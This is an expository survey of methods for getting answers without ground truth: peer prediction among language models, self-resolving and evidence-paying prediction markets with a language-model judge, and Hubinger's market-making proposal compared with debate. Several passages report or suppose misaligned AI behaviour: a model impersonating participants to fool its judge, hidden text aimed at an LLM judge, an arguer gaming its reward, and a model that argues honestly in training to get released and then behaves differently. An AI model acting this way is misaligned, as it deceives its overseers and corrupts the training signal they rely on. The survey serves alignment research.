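Groups of language models often lack such a minority. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues collected 125 votes per question from five models in three families, and tested majority voting, weighting votes by confidence, and the surprisingly popular rule. None of these methods consistently beat a single answer. On 35 very hard yes-or-no questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. When several models failed the same mathematics problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The models were also better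 at predicting other models' answers than at telling what was true.

Some of this agreement has nothing to do with knowledge. The team showed models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35. Such shared habits can raise a score based on how well one answer predicts another, even when the answers carry no information.

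Some evidence points the other way. Mytsyk and colleagues report that *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found surprisingly likely answers to be more truthful on a test of popular misconceptions, such as the belief that the Bible names the forbidden fruit as an apple. The models' training data contains both the misconception and its correction, so the correct answer is available to them. Qiu and colleagues also checked that their score does not just reward similarity to an honest majority, by using equal numbers of honest and deceptive models and by mixing model families. Weak experts still detected the deception. But the deceptive models in these tests were instructed to lie. If every model made the same mistake without being told to, there would be no correct answer to compare it with.

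Questions of value have a similar problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a related method that also trains without labels. The researchers invented a judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than random guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. A developer with a particular standard in mind, such as how warm a chatbot should be with a suicidal user, cannot expect models to discover it by predicting one another.

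Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted agreement as a warning, so that the system looks up evidence or defers when models are likely to share a mistake. A developer could also add people to the pool, because the formula for source and target doesn't require the target to come from a model. The target could be an answer that a person reached after a week of research. A model's answer would then score higher the better it helped the expert predict that person's conclusion, including any mistakes in it.

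## Markets that settle without an outside answer

Peer prediction scores people's answers, but the developer still has to combine them. A prediction market combines them into one probability, but it needs an event that shows who was right. Some questions have no such event. Nobody will observe whether Hillary Clinton would have won the 2016 US election without Russian interference, and no official result will show which AI model is best at reviewing contracts. Researchers have therefore designed markets that settle using the traders' own forecasts or evidence the traders submit.

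### Betting on the closing price

The simplest version pays traders according to the market's closing price. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) raises the obvious objection that a trader who knows the answer loses money whenever misinformed traders push the price the wrong way and it stays there. In an ordinary market, that trader could ignore the crowd and wait for the outcome. Here, everyone has a reason to guess what the others will guess, which the economist John Maynard Keynes compared to a beauty contest judged on average opinion.

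*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market that settles without an outside answer as a bubble with no fundamental value. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams reply that stock markets have no final settlement either, yet their traders follow how companies perform. The comparison is limited because a share is also a claim on a company's profits, while the value of these contracts depends only on other traders.

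Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams nevertheless expected traders to bet honestly. To guess what others will do, traders need something that everyone notices, and the only obvious candidate is the question itself. They called this the "face value" hypothesis and tested it with six people over ten rounds. Each round, they randomly split the six into two groups of three and asked both for the probability of drawing a black ball from the same hidden urn. Participants saw the results of five sample draws, one minute apart, and traded under a market scoring rule. One group's market settled on the true share of black balls and the other's on its own closing price. Both markets closed at an unannounced random moment, so it was risky to wait and place one large final bet.

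The markets that settled on their own price were slightly more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.012 compared with 0.033 for the ordinary markets. Almost all of this difference comes from one round, in which 28% of the balls were black and the ordinary market closed at 72%. Without that round, the errors are 0.013 and 0.014. The two markets closed 14 percentage points apart on average. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020), a follow-up study, found that the two kinds of market were practically equivalent in average accuracy, and that prices in matching markets moved together significantly more than prices in randomly paired ones.

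These results show that betting on the closing price does not have to turn into a beauty contest, but they are weaker evidence about whether it would stay honest outside the laboratory. In the 2018 experiment, the instructions described the price as the market's judgment in light of the draws, which may have encouraged participants to take the question at face value. Two of the six participants could not clearly explain how the payments differed. Nobody had an outside reason to move the price, and Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say that the slightest sign of manipulation might undo the convention.

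An urn also gives traders a plain fact to converge on. If the question were how warm a chatbot should be with a suicidal user, traders might converge on the popular view because it is the most noticeable, and a trader with a better-informed minority view would have a reason to bet against their own judgment.

In a larger project, whose results were published in 2019, researchers opened markets on whether scientific findings would replicate, and the prices correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes. The replications took so long that the researchers paid traders according to the final prices. However, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* points out that the traders had expected the replications to settle their bets, so they had the usual reasons to be honest. The project is therefore not stronger evidence that traders are honest when a market settles without an outside answer.

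The blogger Peter McCluskey explains the danger of manipulation in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024). In an ordinary market, when someone pushes the price away from the truth, other traders can profit by pushing it back. If the closing price settles the bets, they can't reliably profit this way, and a determined manipulator may be able to set the price at will.

### Paying by the last forecast

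Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, proposed a more careful design, which they published in its final form in 2025:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier forecasts, adds what they know and reports a new probability. Nobody trades twice.
2. After every report, the market ends with a small fixed probability α.
3. When it ends, the last forecast takes the place of the answer.
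4. The last k traders receive a flat fee. Each earlier trader receives a payment for moving the forecast closer to the last one.

If the last forecast is r, a trader who changed the probability from p to q receives

b × [r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

This is the logarithmic market scoring rule, averaged over the two possible answers, weighted by the last forecast. With b = $100 and a last forecast of 80%, a trader who moved the probability from 50% to 70% receives $16.70. Moving it to 80% would have earned the most, $19.27.

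Traders never know whether they are among the last k, so each has a reason to take the forecast seriously. If the designer wants about 100 scored traders and sets k at 45, Srinivasan and colleagues recommend an ending probability of 1/(100 + 45), or about 0.7%. A trader then has a 73% chance of being scored and otherwise gets the flat fee. The intermediate payments cancel, as under the ordinary rule, so the operator loses at most $69.31 on a yes-or-no question, plus the 45 fees.

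### Why the last trader can stand in for the truth

The last trader has seen every earlier forecast, so they know at least as much as anyone before them. An earlier trader who thinks the probability is 70% expects later information to raise the forecast in some cases and lower it in others. If everyone is honest, these changes average out, so the trader's best guess at the last forecast is also 70%. Reporting 70% then earns the highest expected payment.

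Later traders also see this trader's report, so a lie can change the forecast that determines the payment. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market stands at 50% and the first trader's private information leads to a belief of either 49% or 99%. The second trader knows almost nothing and will more or less copy the first. Suppose the first trader believes 49%. If the second trader's forecast settled the payment, reporting 49% would earn the first trader roughly nothing and reporting 99% would earn about $64 at b = $100, because the rule pays well for agreement on an extreme forecast, whether or not it is true.

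Their solution is to put enough other traders in between. If many people with independent information report after the liar, their reports outweigh the lie. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a trader's own report can shift their expectation of the last forecast by at most

¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × (1 − δ)^k

Here η is the lowest probability, under either answer, of any piece of private information a trader might receive. The number 1 − δ measures how similar the information would look under the two answers, and equals 1 if it would look identical. Suppose each trader has a clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Then η is 0.3 and 1 − δ is 0.917, and 45 later traders are enough to keep the shift below one percentage point. If the clues are right 60% of the time, it takes 149 later traders.

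Honesty can become the best strategy well before the shift is that small. If each clue can point only to yes or to no, the theorem requires just six later traders, because the only believable lie is a large one. If what traders might know can differ more finely, smaller lies become believable and the theorem requires more later traders.

### What the honest equilibrium assumes

The honest equilibrium depends on several assumptions. Traders must be rational, care only about their expected payment and start with the same beliefs about how everyone's information relates to the answer. Different information must lead to different forecasts, so that later traders can infer what earlier ones knew. Every trader must have some useful information, but no single piece of information may be too strong. Traders' information must also be independent given the answer, meaning that they do not share the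 same mistakes.

Copies of one language model would violate the last assumption. Suppose five copies all rely on the same clue, which is right 70% of the time, and each treats the earlier forecasts as independent evidence. The last copy's forecast would rise to 98.6%, although the five together know no more than one copy does, and the market would reward the earlier copies for agreeing.

As in peer prediction, traders could also all repeat the same forecast, which pays nothing after the first trader, or all reverse their answers, which pays as much as honesty but would be hard to coordinate. The most harmful equilibrium arises if the operator tries to pay people sooner by scoring each trader against the one a fixed, even number of places later. Traders can then alternate between forecasts of 0% and 100%, so that each forecast contradicts the previous one and exactly matches the one used to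 score it. In theory, every trader then receives an infinite payment. Scoring everyone against the same last trader prevents this.

A designer could also run two markets on the same question and use each to settle the other. Traders could no longer influence the forecast that decides their pay, but they would have a reason to shift their reports towards the beliefs everyone started with. This incentive also fades once the other market has enough traders. Srinivasan and colleagues prefer a single market because each of two markets would contain only half the information.

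McCluskey considers the random ending an important improvement. If 5 of 100 traders are manipulators, he estimates a 5% chance that one of them makes the last forecast. Manipulators who trade earlier also do some damage, because honest traders cannot distinguish their reports from real information. With clues that are right 70% of the time, it takes about 13 honest traders on average to cancel five false reports in the same direction. A market with 95 honest traders has more than enough, but 20 would leave little margin, and a manipulator who can open accounts freely can outnumber the honest traders.

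McCluskey is also less sure that traders will be honest when they know that no outside answer will arrive. He finds honesty a more reasonable assumption if there is at least a small chance of one. A developer could create that chance by having experts research a random sample of questions and settling those markets on the experts' answers. The other markets would settle on the last forecast.

The design also depends on later traders being wiser than earlier ones. McCluskey's example is a market in early 2020 on whether a social media site should suppress claims that COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak. By 2024 the evidence was better but still didn't settle the matter, so rewarding traders in 2020 for predicting later estimates would have been useful. He expects such a market to be pointless for questions nobody will ever know more about, such as how many angels can fit on the head of a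 pin.

Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step and suggest data collection for machine learning as one use. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams got encouraging results in their experiments, but they tested a different rule, which had no flat fees and did not require many people to trade between a forecast and its settlement.

### Paying for evidence as well as forecasts

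Even if every trader is honest, a self-resolving market produces only a number. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes also paying traders for evidence and using it to settle the question. Co-author Yiling Chen also helped design the self-resolving market, and two co-authors work at the AI company Gensyn.

Gensyn's *Markets That Explain Themselves* gives the example of a market on whether GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6 is better at reviewing a certain kind of contract clause. A lawyer submits a clause that GPT-5 misreads and Claude reads correctly. She gets paid for it without having to bet on either model. Someone who expects Claude to win can buy shares in that answer as usual. Once traders have submitted a set number of clauses, the market settles, and the clauses remain as a test that anyone can reuse.

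The payment comes from a change to the logarithmic market scoring rule. In the ordinary rule, the liquidity parameter b, which sets the size of the stakes, stays fixed. Here it falls as good evidence accumulates. Suppose a trader's evidence lowers it from b to b − x, and the trader changes the probability of each answer i from pᵢ to qᵢ. If answer i wins, the trader receives

(b − x) × ln qᵢ − b × ln pᵢ

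Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so multiplying ln qᵢ by a smaller number makes the payment larger. To find what an honest trader expects, weight each possible payment by the trader's own probability qᵢ and add them up:

Σ qᵢ × [(b − x) × ln qᵢ − b × ln pᵢ]

Separating the terms that contain x gives

b × Σ qᵢ × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) + x × (−Σ qᵢ × ln qᵢ)

The first part pays for improving the forecast and is zero if the trader agrees with the market. The second part pays for evidence and equals the drop in b multiplied by the entropy of the trader's forecast. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when all answers are equally likely.

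Suppose a piece of evidence lowers b from $100 to $90, and the trader leaves the forecast unchanged. The expected payment is $6.93 at a price of 50%, where the entropy is 0.693, and $1.99 at 95%, where the entropy is 0.199. A trader who submits the same evidence and also moves the price from 50% to 70% expects $8.23 for the forecast and $6.11 for the evidence.

Someone who only submits evidence cannot lose money, which should attract experts who do not want to gamble. The payment still depends on the outcome. At a price of 95%, the $1.99 is a weighted average of $0.51 if the favourite wins and $29.96 if it loses. A contributor whose evidence shows the market is wrong therefore expects much more than $1.99.

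Paying for evidence does not raise the operator's maximum loss. The payments between the first and last trader cancel again, so a yes-or-no market that starts with b = $100 still costs the operator at most $69.31 for forecasts and evidence together. Evidence reduces the stakes for everyone who trades later. This gives contributors a reason to submit early and people who plan to trade later a reason to keep other people's evidence out.

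Hossain and colleagues show that the market can also sell shares, as commercial platforms do. The expected payments are the same for traders who move the price to match their beliefs, but a trade that consists only of evidence can move the price in the wrong direction. Suppose traders hold 100 more shares in "yes" than in "no". If new evidence lowers b from $100 to $90, the price of "yes" rises from 73.1% to 75.2%, even if the evidence favours "no". Anyone who reads the price as a probability could be misled until somebody sells "yes" or buys "no".

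### Settlement by lottery

Traders do best to submit all their evidence when an outside event settles the question, but they have a reason to hide some of it when the evidence itself settles it. For example, someone who has bet on Claude would rather not submit a clause that Claude gets wrong. If the evidence is split 51 to 49, a few missing items could change the winner.

Hossain and colleagues reduce this temptation by drawing the winner in a weighted lottery. After traders have submitted K items, let sᵢ be the share that supports answer i. Answer i wins with probability

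e^(sᵢ/τ) / Σ e^(sⱼ/τ)

When the temperature τ is low, the answer with the most support nearly always wins. When it is high, the lottery gives all answers nearly equal chances, and hiding evidence makes little difference. A trader who holds m of the K items and withholds some can change their own expectation of the result by a total of at most m/(τK) across all answers.

Suppose a trader holds 10 of 100 items and the designer tolerates a shift of 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points for each of two answers. The temperature must then be at least 10/(100 × 0.05) = 2. If 90% of the evidence supports Claude and 10% supports GPT-5, Claude's chance of winning is

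1 / (1 + e^(−0.8/2)) = 60%

The table shows how the protection against hidden evidence trades off against a reliable result for the same trader.

| Temperature | Largest shift from withholding | Chance of winning with 90% support | Chance of winning with 100% support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 99.97% | 99.995% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 83% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 69% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 60% | 62% |

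Hossain and colleagues also prove a bound on how much money a trader can make by withholding evidence, which the limit on the shift in beliefs does not directly provide. With b = $100 and the same trader, keeping the possible gain below $1 under this bound requires a temperature of about 42. At that temperature, even when the evidence is unanimous, the side it supports wins only 50.6% of the time. The bound is very conservative because at high temperatures every realistic forecast is close to 50%, so small shifts hardly change the payments. A lower temperature would probably be enough.

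A blunt lottery also gives traders very little reward for forecasting. At a temperature of 2, a trader who is certain that the evidence will end up 90 to 10 can profitably move the price only from 50% to 60%, and expects to earn about $2. In a market that settles on an outside event, a trader who was certain of the right answer could earn almost $69. Most of the incentive is therefore to submit evidence, and the price gives little information about which model is better.

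Hossain and colleagues accept that large holders of evidence make the result less sharp, but reply that the lottery only decides who gets paid. The sponsor can ignore it and read the answer from the evidence, for example by choosing the model that most items support. This is a good reply for a developer who wants a test set or a training label, because they never have to use the random winner. But the developer can then no longer treat the price as the probability that the answer is right, which is the main reason to run a prediction market.

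The reply also assumes that the evidence is representative once everyone has submitted all they have, but it may not be, because people look for whatever earns money. For comparisons of AI models, Hossain and colleagues suggest scoring each question by the number of models that fail it divided by the number that succeed. With four models, a question that only one answers correctly scores 3, and one that three answer correctly scores 1/3. Questions that all or none answer correctly score zero. This produces a useful collection of difficult cases, but a model that beats the others on most of them may still do worse on ordinary work. If many contributors know the weaknesses of GPT-5 and few know those of Claude, the count also reflects what people looked for.

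The theorems assume that traders already have their evidence, though Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that good evidence usually takes effort to produce. The theorems also require an estimate of how much evidence the largest trader holds, since this determines the temperature. A company whose own model is under comparison could have thousands of test cases, spread them over many accounts, and care much more about winning than about the payments.

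### Using a model to check the evidence

The guarantees cover withholding true evidence but not inventing false evidence. A trader who can get a false item accepted earns money for it and shifts the lottery in their favour. Hossain and colleagues rule out peer prediction as a check because the reviewers may have bets of their own.

They propose a language model as the judge instead. When a trader submits an item, the model accepts or rejects it and gives its reasons. It should reject items that are irrelevant, wrong or too similar to earlier ones. For a limited time, anyone can then bid a deposit for the right to dispute the decision. The highest bidder writes a counter-argument, and the model decides again based on the whole history. If it reverses its decision, the challenger gets the deposit back and a small reward. Otherwise the platform keeps the deposit. Trading fees pay for running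 the model.

Deposits discourage frivolous disputes, but the same model rules on the appeal. A challenger who knows the model is wrong won't appeal if it is likely to repeat its ruling, and one who is good at persuading it can profit from a bad argument. Kenton and colleagues' trained model learned to impersonate other participants to its judge, and a contributor could hide similar text in an item. In a comparison of GPT-5 and Claude, the judge might also come from one of the two developers. Hossain and colleagues concede that the judge is a single point of failure and expect better models to make fewer errors, but better models will also help people write convincing false evidence.

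If an outside event settles the market, a mistake by the judge costs money but cannot change the answer. For this case, Hossain and colleagues suggest asking the model for its forecast before and after it reads an item, and measuring the item's quality by how much the forecast changes. A duplicate item should not change the forecast. But the measure counts movement in any direction. If a misleading item moves the forecast from 50% to 70% and a correction moves it back, both items count as good evidence and both lower b, even though the forecast ends where it started. The ordinary scoring rule avoids this problem because the payments for moving a forecast away and back cancel.

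Checking also takes time, and traders would not want to wait. Hossain and colleagues let each trade go through immediately at the worst price the unchecked evidence could justify, then refund the difference once the evidence is checked. They prove that everyone ends up paying the same as if the market had stopped for every check.

Gensyn defends settlement by judgment on the grounds that commercial markets already depend on it. In 2025, traders on Polymarket staked hundreds of millions of dollars on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, wore a suit. The answer changed from yes to no during nine days of disputes, and token holders decided it in a vote weighted by how many tokens each held. Evidence that anyone can inspect would improve on such a vote, but it would not have decided what counts as a suit, and many questions about how an AI model should behave depend on similar definitions.

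Nobody appears to have tried an evidence market. Hossain and colleagues report no experiment, and the research listed on Gensyn's *machines that predict the future* page up to October 2026 includes none. The nearest working system is Gensyn's Delphi, launched in April 2026, where AI models settle the markets. According to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*, the model's weights cannot change after the market opens, and anyone can rerun it to verify the result. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* acknowledges that the AI judge can be wrong but argues that users can trace an error to a particular prompt and model. Rerunning the model would reveal tampering but not a wrong judgment, because the model would give the same answer again.

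Delphi tests settlement by a model but does not test paying people for evidence. A first trial of the full design could compare two models whose scores on a large hidden test the organisers already know. The organisers could then check whether the submitted evidence favoured the better model, how much of it was false, and whether people who had bet on the losing side withheld evidence.

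## Market making: predicting where a person's opinion will settle

In an evidence market, traders supply evidence and the evidence settles their bets. A person could instead settle the bets by reading everything the traders submit and then giving an opinion. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) turns a version of this idea into a training method. One model predicts what a person will think after reading the arguments on a question, and another model writes the arguments. If training works, the predicting model can immediately give the answer that the person would reach only after a long discussion.

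The result would be a model that quickly predicts the judgment a person would reach after deliberating. Ought had a similar goal when it tried to predict people's slow judgments from their quick ones. Market making adds a second model that keeps searching for arguments the first model's prediction doesn't yet account for.

### The training loop

Hubinger labels the two models M and Adv, but "predictor" and "arguer" describe them better. For a yes-or-no question, training works like this:

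1. The predictor reads the question and forecasts the probability that the person will finally give to "yes".
2. The arguer, which can query the predictor, writes the argument that will change the forecast most, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new forecast.
4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until the forecast stops changing or they reach a limit.
5. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

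The developer then adjusts both models and moves on to another question. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and throws the arguer away.

In the invented example below, the question is whether a regional subsidy created jobs. After reading all four arguments, the person gives a probability of 45%.

| Round | Forecast before | Argument | Forecast after | Shift | Predictor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
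| 1 | 40% | The region gained 5,000 jobs after the subsidy began | 70% | 0.30 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 70% | Neighbouring regions without a subsidy grew just as fast | 35% | 0.35 | 0.823 |
| 3 | 35% | Those regions had a new port, which explains part of their growth | 45% | 0.10 | 0.709 |
| 4 | 45% | The port employs fewer people than its owners expected | 44% | 0.01 | 0.688 |

Each model needs a loss, a number that training makes as small as possible. Let p_t be the forecast before argument t, p_{t+1} the forecast after it, and p* the person's final probability. With the logarithmic score for the predictor and simple distance for the arguer, the losses are

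predictor's loss = −p* ln p_t − (1 − p*) ln(1 − p_t)

arguer's loss = −|p_{t+1} − p_t|

The predictor's loss is lowest when its forecast equals the person's final probability. This loss applies to every forecast, including the first, so the predictor learns to forecast that final probability before it has seen any arguments. In the example, a fully trained predictor would forecast 45% from the start. No forecast follows the last argument, so the developer can run the predictor once more or use the person's answer instead.

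The arguer's reward grows with how far the forecast moves in either direction. Once the job figures have pushed the forecast up to 70%, the arguer gets the largest reward for showing why those figures are misleading. The person has to read the arguments only once, because the arguer's reward for most rounds comes from the predictor. This saves human time, but early in training the predictor may respond to arguments that wouldn't change the person's mind, and the arguer then learns to produce those arguments.

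### Why it resembles a market

Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the person says yes. A trader with $100 has an argument that would raise the probability of a yes to 70%. The trader buys 250 contracts and presents the argument, after which the contracts are worth $175 on average, a profit of $75. If the argument would instead lower the probability to 10%, the trader can buy "no" contracts at 60 cents each and expect to make $50.

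In general, a trader with budget B who moves the probability from p to q expects a profit of

B × (q − p)/p if the probability rises, or B × (p − q)/(1 − p) if it falls

provided the bets are too small to move the price themselves. Larger shifts are more profitable, so the trader looks for the argument with the greatest effect, as the arguer does. The predictor plays the part of a market maker, the dealer who sets the prices at which others can trade.

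If the price is stable even though traders could profit by shifting the person's opinion, they presumably have no argument that would shift it much. Hubinger concludes that a stable price reflects every argument a trader could make, including those nobody has made yet. Traders who can influence the outcome are a danger in most prediction markets, but this market needs them because the outcome is a person's opinion and they influence it with arguments. Hubinger compares the point at which no further argument would change the person's mind to a reflective equilibrium, philosophers' term for beliefs that remain stable after full reflection.

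### Answers longer than yes or no

A system that answers only yes or no is of limited use, particularly since it gives no reasons and will sometimes be wrong. Hubinger therefore extends the method to written answers. The predictor assigns a probability to every answer the person might write, which a language model can do by predicting one word at a time. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the person finally writes.

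The arguer now earns a reward when the predictor's earlier forecast turns out to be a poor prediction of its next one. One measure of this is

Σ P_new(a) × ln(P_new(a) / P_old(a))

where the sum covers all possible answers a. Suppose the question is what Maria, the insurance worker, should do about nursing. The predictor gives 50% to "retrain now", 30% to "try weekend care work first" and 20% to "stay in insurance". The arguer then points out that two local hospitals pay their trainees but prefer people with experience, and the probabilities change to 20%, 70% and 10%. The arguer's reward is 0.34. Had the forecast stayed the same, it would have been zero.

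The trained predictor would still give only conclusions, though a person could ask for an explanation as a separate question. Researchers have also extended the idea from opinions to decisions in general.

### Buying truth from a liar

Hubinger found that his method resembled an earlier one from Katja Grace's "How to buy a truth from a liar". Grace proposed paying an untrustworthy expert each time their information changes your mind. The expert may start by misleading you, but can then earn more by correcting the false impression. Ideally, the payments stop only when you believe the truth, because nothing more the expert could tell you would change your mind.

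Paul Christiano eventually decided the scheme would not work, because an expert who plans ahead earns the most by revealing information in very small pieces. Suppose an expert knows four facts that favour "yes" and four that favour "no", each of which doubles the odds in its direction. You start at 50% and pay $1 for each percentage point your opinion moves. If the expert reveals the four favourable facts together, your opinion rises to 94%, and the four unfavourable ones then bring it back to 50%, for a total of $88. If the expert alternates between single facts for and against, your opinion moves between 50% and 67% eight times, and you pay $133 for the same information. Splitting each fact into hints would raise the total to almost $139.

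A myopic model maximises only the reward of its current step. A myopic arguer would present all four favourable facts together, because no smaller selection moves the forecast as far, and then all four unfavourable ones. Training each step on its own reward removes one incentive to plan ahead, but Hubinger acknowledges that it does not guarantee a myopic model.

The predictor has to be myopic too. Its forecasts affect what the arguer writes, and so what the person reads. A predictor that planned ahead could choose forecasts that lead the arguer to write arguments whose effect on the person is easy to predict, even if the person ended up with a worse answer.

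Hubinger suggests that a person inspect both models for planning, with the predictor's help, and that the developer add a penalty to the loss if the person finds any. This assumes that people can recognise planning inside a model and that the predictor helps honestly. In a later reply, Hubinger guessed that simply scaling up the methods of the time would produce a predictor that deceived its users. He presented market making as a good target to train towards, but left open how to make a model pursue it.

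To discourage lying, Hubinger would also save a copy of the arguer with each argument, so that later arguments could quote the copy's answers under questioning or evidence from inside the model. If this exposed a lie, the forecast would move back and the later argument would earn the reward. That alone would not deter a myopic arguer, which optimizes only for its reward in the current round. But the predictor is trained to forecast the person's final opinion, so it should learn that exposed lies have no lasting effect. Once it ignores them, the arguer gets no reward for lying, even in the first round. This works only if the person can tell real exposures from false accusations.

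### How debate differs

Hubinger based market making on debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise models with more knowledge than their judges. Two models take turns defending opposing answers and replying to each other, and a judge decides which made the better case. Debate is zero-sum, so each model has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Debate works if honest arguments tend to beat dishonest ones when both sides argue as well as possible.

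Market making replaces the two opponents in a debate with one arguer that can change sides in every round. A debate compares two answers, but the arguer can raise others that the predictor has overlooked. Hubinger therefore expects the final opinion to take account of more arguments, though he is not very confident of this.

Hubinger considers the timing of the rewards a bigger difference between debate and market making. A debater has to plan several moves ahead to win, so a developer cannot forbid planning altogether. The most the developer can require is that each model care only about the current debate. A model that cared about later ones might argue honestly throughout training to get released, and then behave differently. Hubinger thinks it would be easier to check that a model does not plan at all than to check where its planning stops. The drawback is that market making needs a second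 model, which the developer must also train safely.

The clearest evidence that debate can improve a training signal comes from a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a model's critiques of its own answers largely prevented accuracy from falling later in training. The critiques therefore helped mainly by making the judge harder to exploit. This gives some reason to expect a similar benefit on questions that nobody can check, but the experiment did not test that, because it used mathematics problems with known answers.

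Debate between models without such training has a weaker record. When GPT-4o debated disputed labels in two expert roles, most of the resulting labels were wrong, and in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's comparison, mutual criticism did not improve the forecasts. Those models were not rewarded for exposing mistakes, so the results are weak evidence about trained debaters. The theory is also incomplete. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists better debate protocols as an open problem, along with the questions of when such methods have desirable equilibria and how large their errors can be.

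### Which method can solve harder problems?

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Researchers use it to compare training methods. They assume that the person can do only fairly short calculations and that the models are perfectly trained, then ask which problems the models would answer correctly.

In comments on Hubinger's post, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that debate can handle harder problems than market making can. The judge in a debate only has to recognise the better of two arguments, whereas market making relies on the person to reach the right conclusion. Shah gave the example of models that have to add up a long list of numbers when each argument may refer to only two numbers and their sum.

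Suppose the list is 3, 5, 2, 7, 1, 4, 6 and 9, which adds up to 37, and a dishonest debater claims 38. Asked for the sum of each half, the debater answers 17 and 21. The opponent accepts 17 and challenges 21. The dishonest debater splits that half into 5 and 16, the opponent challenges 16, and the judge can see that 6 and 9 make 15. The judge never adds up the first half but can trust the 17, because the opponent would have challenged it if it were wrong. Each round halves the list, so eight numbers take three rounds and 1,024 take ten.

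In market making, nobody has a reason to challenge the arguer's claim about the sum of half a list, so the person has no reason to believe it. The person would need to see every addition, which takes 1,023 arguments for a list of 1,024 numbers. Shah concluded that, with a limited number of rounds, market making can solve only problems that have a short proof the person can check.

Hubinger replied that the arguer could cite the predictor's own answers to simpler questions. The person would then accept only two kinds of argument:

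- A list with one number adds up to that number.
- A longer list adds up to z because the predictor says that the first half adds up to x and the second half to y, and x + y = z.

The proof is by induction, starting with the shortest lists. If the predictor gave the wrong sum for a list with one number, the arguer could correct it and earn a reward. A predictor that leaves the arguer nothing to gain must therefore get these lists right. For a list of two numbers, the predictor's answers for both halves are correct, so the only argument the person will accept leads to the correct total. The predictor must also get this total right, and the same reasoning applies to lists of four, eight and so on. A perfectly trained predictor would give the sum of 1,024 numbers at once.

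Hubinger generalised this argument to other problems and listed the results in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020). The table adds Shah's estimate and a version of market making in which arguments can point to texts too long for the person to read in full. It lists the classes from easiest to hardest, although theorists have not proved that every class is strictly harder than the one before it.

| Method | Class of problems | What the class contains |
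|---|---|---|
| Market making, arguments must stand alone | NP | Problems whose solutions have a short proof |
| Debate | PSPACE | Problems a computer can solve with limited memory, perhaps very slowly |
| Market making, arguments may cite the predictor | EXP | Problems a computer can solve in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Problems whose solutions have a proof of exponential length |
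| Market making with pointers to long texts | R | Every yes-or-no problem that a computer program can settle |

These results are lower bounds, so later proofs could raise them. They also assume that training finds the best possible predictor and that the person follows the prescribed rules perfectly. Another commenter pointed out that a real predictor would make mistakes. If each of 1,023 additions has a 99.9% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all are right is only 36%. Training might then fail to reward the correct total.

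### Circular arguments

Shah's main reply was that the person would have to trust the predictor on questions they could not check. The arguer could claim that 8 − 5 = 2 because the predictor gives 8 as the answer to 2 + 5, and elsewhere claim that 2 + 5 = 8 because the predictor gives 2 as the answer to 8 − 5. Each claim follows from the other, but both are false. Anyone would notice the error in sums this small, so Shah asks readers to imagine much longer equations in which the person can check each algebraic step but not the answer.

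Adding up a list avoids the problem because each claim depends on claims about shorter lists, down to lists of one number. One commenter suggested that a sensible person would generally trust arguments built on simpler cases, because a partly trained predictor is more likely to get the simpler cases right. Correct answers would then spread from simple questions to harder ones. Shah accepted this for arithmetic but doubted that most questions have an obvious simpler case. For example, it is hard to name one for the question of whether a chatbot should offer warmth to a suicidal user.

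Hubinger argued that the person could, in theory, ensure that claims about any computable problem depend only on simpler claims. Shah replied that people could not do this in practice, just as they could not write down a reward that captured everything they wanted. But he thought circular arguments for false claims might usually fail, since a false claim is likely to conflict with some other argument.

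Debate gives the person more protection here, because an opponent can point out a circular argument if the circle is short enough to fit into the debate. Another participant in the discussion proposed charging debaters a fee each time they ask to examine a claim more closely. A debater with a sound argument would get the fee back by winning, while one with a circular argument would keep paying and never reach a claim the judge could confirm.

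Shah also questioned whether training would settle on the truth. Suppose the models have to predict how many of a set of coins landed heads. The person can look at one coin at a time and counts each unseen coin as half a head, so every coin the arguer reveals moves the person's estimate by 0.5. If the predictor always gives the correct total and the arguer always reveals every coin, the arguer gets no reward. It could get some reward by sometimes revealing a random coin and sometimes revealing nothing, because the predictor could not predict what the person would see.

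Hubinger did not count such an arguer as myopic, because it benefits from how its own habits have trained the predictor. Shah replied that ordinary training might well produce this behaviour and asked how a developer would prevent it. The inductive proof does not resolve this question, because it describes what a perfect predictor would do, not how training would produce one.

### When a settled opinion is wrong

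Even a perfectly trained model would only predict what a person will think. Hubinger concedes that some false arguments may convince people more than any true one, even after they have heard every reply. The MicroTalk experiments had a milder form of this problem, since better writing made arguments more persuasive but not detectably more reliable.

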